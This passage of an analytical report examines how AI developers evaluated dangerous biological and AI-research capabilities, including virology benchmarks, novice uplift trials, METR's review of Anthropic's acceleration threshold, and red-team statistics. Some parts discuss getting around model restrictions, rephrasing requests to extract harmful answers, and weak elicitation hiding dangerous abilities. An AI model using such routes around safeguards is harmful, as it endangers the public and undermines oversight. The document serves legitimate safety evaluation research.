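The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio also tested the agent by hand. On ten questions that required finding and combining several publications, the agent answered four correctly, while o3, an earlier OpenAI model, averaged 1.5. This exaggerates the difference somewhat, because SecureBio had chosen questions that o3 usually got wrong. Its testers still thought the ability to combine sources would be useful to someone planning an attack. Seven other experts spent three to five hours each with the model. They expected it to be most helpful to graduate students with laboratory experience, and found that it still made errors that could set a semi-experienced person back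 by months.

An outside analysis, *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, concludes that the agent performed much like o3 on OpenAI's tests of dangerous capabilities. If that is right, either the agent didn't need its safeguards or o3 should have had them too. The second is quite possible, since OpenAI had described its earlier models as close to the threshold.

News coverage made the precaution sound like a finding. Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025) correctly reported that ChatGPT agent was the first OpenAI product classified as High. But it explained that this "means the model can provide meaningful assistance" to novices, when OpenAI had written only that it might.

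### The Virology Capabilities Test

The clearest claim that AI had overtaken biologists came from the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety developed with university researchers. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN 52 An Expert Virology Benchmark*, virologists with PhDs wrote and checked its 322 questions. These are about why a laboratory procedure has gone wrong and what to do about it, whereas most knowledge tests are about facts. Many include images, and the writers tried to choose problems whose answers would be hard to find with a web search.

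For the human baseline, virologists answered questions from their own specialities. They had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*). The virologists averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and outscored 94% of the virologists on questions in their own specialities.

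An average of 22.1% looks surprisingly low for specialists working in their own field. Part of the reason is the scoring. Each question has between four and ten statements, and an answer counts only if the person picks all the true ones and none of the false ones. Suppose there are five statements and someone judges each correctly with probability *q*, independently of the others. The chance of getting the whole question right is

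$$q^5$$

A score of 22.1% then corresponds to judging about 74% of the statements correctly, and o3's 43.8% to about 85%. Real statements within a question are probably not independent, but this calculation shows how all-or-nothing scoring can turn a moderate lead into a score twice as high. The scoring method probably also explains why people averaged 40% on the virology questions that OpenAI used, which SecureBio had also supplied. Scores from different versions of the test are hard to compare for other reasons. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a language model from November 2026, counts only 279 questions in the full test and uses the 107 that need no images. The experts scored 21.1% on those 107.

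The test conditions also made things harder for the experts. A virologist with a failed experiment would normally ask a colleague or try something else the next day. The experts' 22.1% score, like the results from Microsoft's hurried transcribers, fairly measures one way of working but not the best that experts can do. The consensus scores in OpenAI's tests suggest that a few virologists would have done considerably better if they had discussed the questions together.

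Even if a model beat experts fairly, a written test would leave out most of what making a weapon requires, including manual skill, access to equipment and the patience to repeat a failed procedure for weeks. Someone who knows which details matter has also described each problem clearly, which a novice may not be able to do. Ho and Berg consider VCT more informative than the other biology tests that developers commonly use. They argue that a model's poor performance on such tests is good evidence that it adds little danger, but that good performance is ambiguous.

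### Trials with novices

Few developers had run a human uplift trial by the time of these decisions. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) credits only one of seven developers, Anthropic, with running one.

Zhang and colleagues ran a larger study on written and computer tasks. They recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments and gave them up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. With language models, the participants' accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%. The study reports that novices became 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. The ratio of the accuracies is closer to 3.5. On VCT, novices scored 5.1% without the models and 27.7% with them, which is above the expert average of 22.2% used in this study. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy did all the written tests, each using the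 models on some and not on others. This comparison controls well for differences in ability, but it includes only a few people.

The best evidence on practical work comes from a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people, mostly undergraduates with minimal laboratory experience, eight weeks to work on five harmless tasks that together resemble the steps of making a virus. All of them could use the internet, but only half could also use AI, which included the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with no safety filters. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks, and the staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

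The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The 95% range for the ratio of these rates is 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters to more than doubling it.

The trial was too small for such a hard set of tasks. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the 6.6% rate they saw in the internet group, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 250 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

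Participants who had AI did better on four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant among all participants. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is therefore more likely than none, and a very large one is unlikely for these models and users.

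The trial is directly relevant to Anthropic's decision because Claude Opus 4 was one of the models available to participants. The top of the estimated range, 2.62, is slightly below the 2.8 that Anthropic considered acceptable. But success in the trial meant completing one laboratory task with the equipment and materials provided, while Anthropic's figure concerned the whole process of acquiring a weapon. The newest models in the trial also came out in August 2025, almost 16 months ago, and no laboratory trial of comparable size appears to have tested models released in 2026.

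### Why test scores and practical help can differ

Someone trying to complete a project has to succeed at every necessary step. If the chances of success at three steps are $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$, the chance of completing the project is roughly

$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times p_3$$

Suppose a novice has a 50% chance of success at each of the first two steps, which mostly require knowledge, and a 2% chance at the third, which requires skilled hands. The novice completes the project 0.5% of the time. With a model that raises the first two chances to 90% but can't help with the third, the novice completes it 1.6% of the time. With a model that only raises the third chance, from 2% to 20%, the novice completes it 5% of the time. The first model would score much higher on a test that averaged the three steps, but a novice using the second would succeed about three times as often.

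The laboratory trial shows several ways a high test score can overstate a model's usefulness. On one task, the models often gave incorrect information that novices couldn't recognize, though an expert might have. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because some skills are easier to copy from a video than from written instructions. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work, so they didn't benefit from the models' ability to interpret images. People who used AI more did not succeed more often, at least on the one task with enough successes to check.

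A test can also understate a model's usefulness. Most tests allow one answer to one question, while a user can ask follow-up questions for hours and compare several models. On one difficult set of questions, Zhang and colleagues found that novices using AI scored 27.8%, while the best model alone scored 21.1%. On most of their other tests, the best model alone outscored novices using AI, which suggests that people often failed to recognise or use its best answers. If users get better at this, uplift could rise without any improvement in the models.

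A model that knows less than any virologist may also still help a beginner by explaining where to start, which is often where beginners give up. ChatGPT agent scored below experts with PhDs on OpenAI's protocol questions, but that result couldn't rule out that it had reached the High threshold, which concerned how much a novice would gain.

### Later models

OpenAI released GPT-5 three weeks after ChatGPT agent. In the *GPT-5* system card, the company treated the version that reasons at length before answering as High in biology, again without definitive evidence. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices.

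Anthropic's tests then began to focus on ASL-4, the level above ASL-3, which concerns more serious threats. Its ASL-4 assessment of Claude Opus 4.5 included an uplift trial on virology. *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of the company's report on its 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview, gives that model's VCT score as 57.4%, up from 48.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. In another virology trial, average scores ranged from 27% for people without AI to 68% with Mythos Preview working as an agent. People assisted by Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for those assisted by Opus 4.6. The error count clearly improved, but a plan with four critical errors would probably still fail.

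### Too early or too late

Sceptics argue that the main obstacles to making a biological weapon are practical skill and access to a well-equipped laboratory, and that the 2025 tests missed both. Ho and Berg, who set out this argument, think it has some merit but may overstate the importance of manual skill, and they add that many people already have access to laboratories. They found no strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but still considered Anthropic "largely justified" because the evidence made the danger plausible and couldn't rule it out.

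The laboratory trial has since strengthened the sceptics' case. The models of summer 2025 probably gave novices little practical benefit, so Opus 4 may not have needed the stricter safeguards. But Anthropic had to decide in May 2025, before the trial began. It expected its filters to block some legitimate questions, but only in a narrow area, and it could remove the filters later. If the model had turned out to be dangerous, releasing it without them would have been harder to reverse. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a group that works on nuclear and biological threats, praises OpenAI for classifying its agent as High without waiting for definitive evidence.

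Other critics think developers have done too little. The virologists' test led its creators to recommend keeping the most dangerous virology skills out of public models, while giving verified researchers access to them. Zhang and colleagues want developers either to show that their models don't make dangerous biology meaningfully easier or to add much stronger safeguards. They cite the finding that 89.6% of the participants who used AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' restrictions. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because people who didn't mention a difficulty may still have had one, and many of the questions may not have triggered a refusal. Only 11% of participants used Opus 4, so the study also provides little evidence about whether the ASL-3 safeguards worked.

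A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, accuses Anthropic of weakening its promises just as it released Opus 4. That charge doesn't depend on how much the model helped novices. The company could change its thresholds because they were voluntary.

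## Declaring the AI-research threshold crossed

Some developers have a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. It concerns how fast a whole company is moving, whereas a biological threshold concerns what people could do with a model. If models help build their successors, new abilities may arrive faster than anyone can test them or prepare for them. In November 2026, Anthropic stated that it had met its own threshold of this kind, based on progress it expected rather than what it had observed.

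### A threshold for pace

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the High level for AI research if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. One sign of the Critical level is that OpenAI can produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keep up that pace for several months.

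Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy gives two ways to meet the threshold. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, defined as within a factor of five. The second, "dramatic acceleration", applies if the company comes to "observe or expect double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities". The pace must be double what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also double the fastest pace it ever sustained without such help, over at least three generations of models. Automation, rather than more staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

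Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. Anthropic's example is a company that normally triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its algorithms each year, for a ninefold gain. At double the rate, the yearly gain would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

A birdwatcher and a program can take the same test, but Anthropic's pace without AI has to be estimated, because there is no copy of the company that has worked for a year without AI. Tests of single research tasks are easier to run but no longer reveal much. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company's best task-based tests had saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the top for the tests to distinguish them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

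Such tests also leave out much of a researcher's job. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but is still far behind them in choosing which goals to pursue.

### Developers with and without AI

METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source software projects they knew well. The trial randomly allowed or disallowed AI for each task. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had cut the time by 20%. Tasks with AI allowed therefore took about one and a half times as long as the developers' impressions implied.

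In *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), METR had an AI agent attempt 18 tasks from two of the same projects. The agent's code passed the projects' own tests on 38% of the tasks, but none of the solutions METR reviewed was good enough to use without more work. A benchmark scored only by automatic tests would have counted the passing solutions as finished tasks.

The trial's result soon went out of date. In February 2026, METR (2026) published data it had begun collecting the previous August. Ten of the original developers now took 18% less time with AI (range 38% less to 9% more), and another 47 developers took 4% less (range 15% less to 9% more). METR thought the true speed-up was probably larger, because some developers had refused to join a study that would make them work without AI on some tasks, and many who did join held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. Finding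 people for the comparison group gets harder as the tools become more useful.

Developers at AI companies still estimate how much AI speeds them up. The LessWrong user wunan quotes a median estimate of a twofold speed-up among heavy users of an earlier Claude model, but doubts it because of METR's trial. When a later survey suggested a fourfold gain, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked what the survey question was and how long people had spent answering it. By October 2026, estimates in informal polls at Anthropic were as high as twelvefold. Someone who thought AI was speeding them up in early 2025, when it was slowing them down, could be right about a large speed-up now, but the trial is a good reason not to take the size of such estimates literally.

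### Anthropic's two risk reports

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied on a staff survey to argue that there was very little risk of its models automating research with catastrophic results. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and agreed with the conclusion, mainly because of other evidence about the model. But it thought the survey provided little support, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that the argument overlooked how much AI might speed up research before it could automate all of it.

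The next report, in August, covered the period to mid-July. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic wrote that Claude produced a "large majority" of the code the company added to its products, and that AI had made the company's research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate that progress had accelerated "by less than a factor of 2". METR saw an unredacted version of the report and calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97. The statement was literally true, but a reader could easily have imagined a much lower number. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is also far too small to measure, as was Microsoft's lead over Karpathy on ImageNet.

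METR said publicly in November that the August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press, 2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations, though, leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

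### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR based those conclusions on an unusually close look at the company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The team held about 15 interviews with staff and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

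The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The original index, from the research group Epoch AI, gives each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, and finds the values that best reproduce the scores, using

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C-D)}}$$

METR found that Anthropic's models climbed this scale 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The table lists that figure alongside other estimates, including two from Anthropic's descriptions of its models collected in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

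| Estimate | Pace compared with earlier progress |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, on releasing Opus 5.5 | at least 1.5× |
| Anthropic, on releasing a Haiku model | about 1.7× |
| METR, AECI including unreleased models | 1.9× (95% range 1.5–2.8) |
| METR, other ways of analysing AECI | 1.1–2.9× |
| METR, including other developers' models | 1.4× |
| METR, overall judgement | about 2× (1.3× or 3× would not be surprising) |

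METR's overall judgement applies to "well-specified" tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. Progress on messier work could be slower. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at released models could still see a single sudden jump in an otherwise unchanged pace, so the result depends heavily on the unreleased models.

The figure of 1.4 has two possible explanations. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would make its progress since then look faster than it was and mean that 1.9 is too high. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case their scores are the misleading ones. The first explanation resembles the problem of weak human baselines, except that the weak baseline would be Anthropic's own older scores.

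Saturation adds to the uncertainty. With *a* set to 1, raising a model's capability by one unit lifts its score from 50% to 73% on a benchmark whose difficulty matches the model's starting capability. On a benchmark three units easier, the same improvement lifts the score only from 95% to 98%. A few errors in the answer key can then hide a large gain or create the appearance of one. METR lists the growing saturation of Anthropic's benchmarks as one way it could be wrong.

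### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

Faster progress doesn't meet the threshold if something other than AI caused it. Epoch AI had already found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of AI capability, and linked it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. METR thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence for this and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it.

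The 80% figure matters because of the threshold's wording. Suppose the earlier pace was 1, the present pace is 2, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, the pace would have been 1.2, so AI has multiplied it by

$$\frac{2}{1.2} \approx 1.7$$

On a strict reading, this is not enough, because the policy also requires double the pace that Anthropic would expect today without AI. If the present pace were 3, the top of METR's plausible range, the same split would give 2.1 and meet the requirement. The policy can also be read more loosely, since it requires only that automation account for a substantial part of the doubling. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) compares the present pace with the fastest earlier one and concludes that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

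Cotra also works out how much faster the researchers themselves would have to be. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithms each contribute a threefold gain per year. If computing power keeps growing at that rate, an 81-fold gain requires algorithms to improve 27-fold, which is three years' progress in one. Better algorithms depend on experiments as well as on people. If labour *L* and computing power for experiments *K* matter equally, the pace of algorithmic progress is proportional to

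$$\sqrt{L \times K}$$

Tripling it with the same *K* requires nine times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra puts the range at four to nine times, then raises the estimate to about ten because each new idea is harder to find than the last. This would be like giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes outside.

A tenfold speed-up is close to the highest estimates in Anthropic's staff polls, and Cotra takes this as some support. That support is weak, since METR gave the polls little weight because people had answered without much thought, and Cotra's own figure could easily be off by a factor of two. Conversely, anyone who doubts that Anthropic's researchers are nearly ten times as fast has a reason to doubt that AI accounts for most of a true doubling.

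Other figures from inside the company are hard to convert into research speed. Anthropic reports that its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. Suppose this means that they write code eight times as fast, and that half of a project used to consist of writing code. The whole project then speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{0.5 + 0.5/8} \approx 1.8$$

Even instant coding would only double the speed of research. Researchers can gain more by choosing projects that need more code, but writing eight times as much code doesn't mean they do eight times as much research.

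### The evidence Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", including estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. Anthropic explained that publishing this evidence could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable concern if the aim is to avoid a race, but the redactions also prevent outsiders from checking METR's main conclusion. The early claims about ImageNet could be corrected because anyone could download the photographs and look at them again.

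Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the published benchmarks. That may be true, but METR also says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were quite unsure how to combine it.

METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, and disclosed two possible conflicts of interest. One team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague checked that person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. It criticised them anyway, which is some reason to trust the rest of what it wrote.

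### Met by expectation

Anthropic announced its decision in investor documents as it prepared to sell shares to the public. Zinner traces the wording through three versions. On 26 October, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said it had met the threshold because of "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not because of what it had observed from current models.

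One day earlier, Anthropic had published its assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2. The company judged that the model did not meet the threshold, though it called this judgement uncertain, and the model did not seem close to replacing all of Anthropic's researchers. The assessment is compatible with the later statement, which is about where the company's research is heading, not about a single model.

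A good argument for acting on expectations is that a benchmark trend shows faster progress only after researchers have built the faster-improving models, so a company that waits for the trend to become clear will prepare too late. For Anthropic, preparing means keeping and analysing logs of all critical AI development, starting ambitious security projects, and testing its models' behaviour and its own safeguards more thoroughly. It has promised to report on this work and let an outside expert review it. Most of these precautions would still be useful if the acceleration turned out smaller than expected.

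The setting makes the company's motives harder to judge. Investors can sue over undisclosed risks, which is a reason to declare the threshold met early. A company about to sell shares may also benefit from seeming to improve its technology faster than anyone else. Neither motive shows that the forecast is wrong, but Anthropic removed the forecasts, among other things, from METR's report. The filing doesn't specify which future models the company means, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when, so even a disappointing year would not clearly prove the decision mistaken.

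## Which lessons carry over to dangerous-capability thresholds

The table puts the perception claims next to the later claims and decisions about dangerous capabilities.

| Claim | Human baseline | Later correction | Effect on the claim | Have machines reached the corrected baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled Faces in the Wild, 2014: 98.52% accuracy | Ten online workers per pair, cropped faces: 97.53% | People scored 99.20% with whole photographs, and the test was too easy to stand for real searches | Narrowed | Yes, in 2015, on this test |
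| ImageNet, 2015: 4.94% error | One researcher: 5.1% | Five trained people scored 3–9 points better than the systems of early 2015 | Wrong about trained people | By 2022 on the original photographs; unknown on ImageNetV2 |
| Baidu on ImageNet, 2015: 4.58% error | The same researcher | At least 200 submissions | Withdrawn | Does not apply |
| Switchboard, 2016: 5.8% error | A vendor's routine work: 5.9% | IBM's best transcriber: 5.1% | Premature | Yes, in 2017 |
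| CallHome, 2016: 11.0% error | The same vendor: 11.3% | IBM's best transcriber: 6.8% | Wrong by a wide margin | Yes, in 2021 |
| Virology Capabilities Test, 2025: 43.8% | Virologists working alone: 22.1% | A laboratory trial found little practical help for novices | Narrowed | No corrected baseline yet |
| Claude Opus 4, 2025: threshold not ruled out | Novices with only the internet; uplift of 2.53× | In the laboratory trial, 5.2% succeeded with AI and 6.6% without | Danger less likely | Does not apply |
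| ChatGPT agent, 2025: threshold not ruled out | Scientists with PhDs: median of 42% on protocol questions | None | None | Below the baseline at the time |
| Anthropic's AI-research threshold, 2026: met by expectation | None; the company's own earlier pace, which METR put at 1.9× slower | None yet | None | Does not apply |

Machines eventually reached all of the stricter human baselines on the original perception tests, after one to seven years. A premature declaration that a threshold has been crossed may likewise come true later, and its main drawback would then be that safeguards were introduced early. However, this conclusion is extrapolated from perception tests, and AI's ability to help with laboratory work may improve on a different timeline.

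### Weak human baselines

*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2025 review by Wei and colleagues of the human baselines in AI evaluations. Researchers used small samples or whoever was easy to recruit, gave people and models different sets of questions, and left out estimates of uncertainty. The ImageNet comparison of 2015 had much the same faults, since Microsoft's system labelled 100,000 photographs and Karpathy, the only person in the baseline, labelled 1,500.

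McCaslin and colleagues cite the same review for two more problems. Some developers report that a model scored "above human average" without saying how expert the humans were. To save money, some also shorten or change a test before giving it to people.

*HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such details matter. It first checked 101 papers that introduced tests in which a model answers questions about pictures. Of these, 52 gave no human score, and another 28 gave one without reporting how many people took the test. Only one mentioned a time limit.

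The researchers then had 153 people answer questions about pictures from ten of these tests. When people saw a picture for 80 milliseconds and only then read the question, they were right 67% of the time. When they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked, they were right 81% of the time. Of 20 models, 13 beat the people who had only a glimpse, and 6 beat the people who had time and knew what to look for.

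Few developers would choose an 80-millisecond glimpse as their baseline, so the 14-point gap exaggerates the problem. But even with unlimited time, people scored 5 points higher if they read the question before looking. On one test of fine visual detail, the published human score was 99%, while Kang and colleagues' participants scored no higher than 61%. The participants couldn't zoom in, and some details may have been too small to see.

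A low human baseline makes a model look more capable, which McCaslin and colleagues warn can exaggerate the risk in a safety test. The virologists' 22.1% may be too low a baseline, since they worked alone and under a time limit. A baseline can also be too high for its purpose. ChatGPT agent scored below the median scientist, but that didn't show that a novice would gain little from it. This second error follows from how developers define their thresholds, and it is probably more harmful because it can lead a developer to release a dangerous model without safeguards.

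Small samples remain a problem too. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on multi-step biosecurity tasks that involve using software, and reports their scores as percentiles among human experts. Those percentiles are coarse if the group of experts is small. With 12 experts, for instance, outscoring one more raises a model by about 8 percentile points. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares earlier trials of whether AI helps people with dangerous tasks. Their samples include 8, 10, 30, 57 and 153 people, and the smaller trials could detect only very large effects.

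### What developers should report

McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM, a reporting standard, to let outsiders judge such comparisons. Version 1 has 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological knowledge. Under the standard, a developer that uses a human baseline should state how many people took part, their qualifications and how it recruited them. It should give their scores with a margin of error and describe any difference between their test and the model's. It should also report how much time they had, what resources they could use and what motivated them to do well.

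Under other criteria, the developer should identify the model version it tested, say which safeguards were active and describe how it tried to get the model's best performance. McCaslin and colleagues also ask which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability, whether the developer chose those scores before the test, and what evidence would have changed its conclusion. If a detail is too sensitive to publish, the developer can show it to an independent body and publish that body's confirmation.

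A developer could meet all 28 STREAM criteria with a badly designed test, because the standard covers only how well the test is reported. It also doesn't fully cover uplift trials with people, although McCaslin and colleagues give some preliminary advice on them.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They compared the reporting on 23 criteria, looking only at question-based tests and not at uplift trials. Each of 16 criteria was met at least partly by at least one report. No report met the other seven, which included giving a sample question, describing elicitation in full and stating what evidence would have refuted the conclusion. All three reports predate the standard, and Reed and colleagues chose them because they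 were among the most detailed available.

A scoring rule can hide progress. OpenAI gave o3 and its predecessor o1 an early version of the Virology Capabilities Test in which each question had one right answer, and both scored 59%. When the test's makers required the models to pick out every correct statement, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. A developer that used only the easier format could have concluded that the new model was no more dangerous than the old one.

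*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends agreeing on thresholds while designing a test, so that nobody argues about them after the scores are in. This would prevent a developer from changing a threshold to suit a launch date. It doesn't help if the test is too small to show whether a model has crossed the threshold, as was the case with Anthropic's uplift trial of Opus 4.

### Replacing a single human score

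Some researchers want to replace the single human figure with a scale. Romero and colleagues define the difficulty of a question by the share *p* of the world's population that could answer it:

$$L = -\log_B(p)$$

If the base *B* is 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and a question that one in 100,000 can answer is at level 5. The researchers estimate a separate base for each kind of ability, such as reasoning or knowledge. A developer could then report a model's level without deciding whether "human" means a student or a specialist.

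Nobody has tested a representative sample of the world's population, so Romero and colleagues start with school tests and similar data, describe the test-takers to a language model, and ask it to estimate how everyone else would do. They checked the method by predicting a full sample's results from those of a subgroup, and report low errors for their best prompts. But extrapolating from one part of a sample to the rest is much easier than extrapolating to countries or age groups that the tests didn't cover.

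Such a scale would still be useful for setting thresholds, for a reason its designers don't discuss. The danger from a weapon depends partly on how many people could make one. If one person in 100,000 can do a task needed to make it, that is about 80,000 people worldwide. If a model lets one person in 1,000 do it, the number rises to 8 million. Hardly any of them would want to cause harm, but a hundredfold increase in the number who could is more relevant to a threshold than a comparison with the average expert.

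*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) proposes comparing AI systems with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. People and systems would do the same private tasks under the same conditions, and each system would receive a percentile for each of ten abilities, such as memory and reasoning. This would be much better than comparing systems with one annotator. But a developer would learn little from it about biological weapons, because a model could beat 99% of adults at virology and still know less than any virologist. Burnell and colleagues also say that these tests can't replace testing a system in its intended use.

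*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a game-like test for AI agents, reduces the role of luck more simply. Ten members of the public try each game. The designers rank those who finish a level by how few actions they needed and take a score near the middle as the baseline, such as the third best of four or five. A middle score depends less on luck than the best of several scores, which is the baseline IBM used for its transcribers. But the test includes only games that people find easy, so it can't show how machines compare with people in general.

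### One dangerous success among many failures

Several systems that were said to match human perception failed on new photographs, in strict identity checks or in background noise. These failures counted against the claims of human parity because people had understood them to cover ordinary conditions, and a machine that fails in many of those conditions isn't as good as a person.

A threshold is different, because a model can cross it by giving dangerous help to one kind of user in one setting. Failures in other settings are then little comfort. Suppose that a user can ask for the same dangerous information in ten ways, and that each way works 10% of the time, independently of the others. The model's average success rate is only 10%, but the user's chance of getting the information is

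$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%$$

McCaslin and colleagues recommend reporting a model's best score as well as its average, because a single dangerous answer could have serious consequences.

The reversal is only partial, because a person who wants to make a weapon has to complete every step, and a model that fails at one of them may be of little use. But many people may try. Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of completing a whole project from 0.5% to 1.6%, and 100 novices try independently. The chance that at least one succeeds then rises from 39% to 80%. A model's failure at a necessary step is therefore reassuring if users have no other way to complete it, but its failure to help most users is much less reassuring.

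Users may also find a way around a step that others failed at. The novices in the laboratory trial had to do everything by hand. *ABC-Bench* reports that OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote and ran instructions for a laboratory robot, which successfully assembled DNA. Such a robot costs money and needs a laboratory, but someone with access to one would depend less on manual skill.

### What a clean test can rule out

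To show that a model has a dangerous ability, testers need to find it once and reproduce it. To rule the ability out, they need to show that a competent search would probably have found it. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a failed search is worth. Let $q_1$ be the chance that one attempt draws a harmful answer from a dangerous model, and $q_0$ the chance that it draws one from an acceptable model. If *n* independent attempts all fail, the odds that the model is dangerous change by a factor of

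$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^n$$

Kaur gives the example of a test with 520 prompts. If a dangerous model gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 100 and an acceptable model to one in 200, a test that finds no harmful answers multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by about 0.07. A developer who started with a 10% probability that the model was dangerous could lower it to under 1%. If the rates are instead one in 1,000 and one in 2,000, the odds are multiplied by 0.77, and the probability falls only to about 8%.

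A test that finds no harmful answers is therefore good evidence about common harms but poor evidence about rare ones. Similarly, a perfect score on 3,000 pairs of strangers couldn't show that a face recognition program was safe for searching millions of faces. Suppose a dangerous model gives harmful answers at twice the rate of an acceptable one. Kaur finds that for harms rarer than about one in 70,000 prompts, even 100,000 prompts with no harmful answer would not halve the odds that the model is dangerous.

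Using better testers can help more than adding prompts. In another of Kaur's examples, a skilled campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If a developer starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, one failed campaign lowers that to 1.2%. But if the testers are less skilled than the developer thinks, and would succeed against only 30% of dangerous models, the same failure should lower it only to 8%. Weak elicitation therefore makes a model look safer than it is, whereas weak effort by the people in a human baseline makes it look more dangerous.

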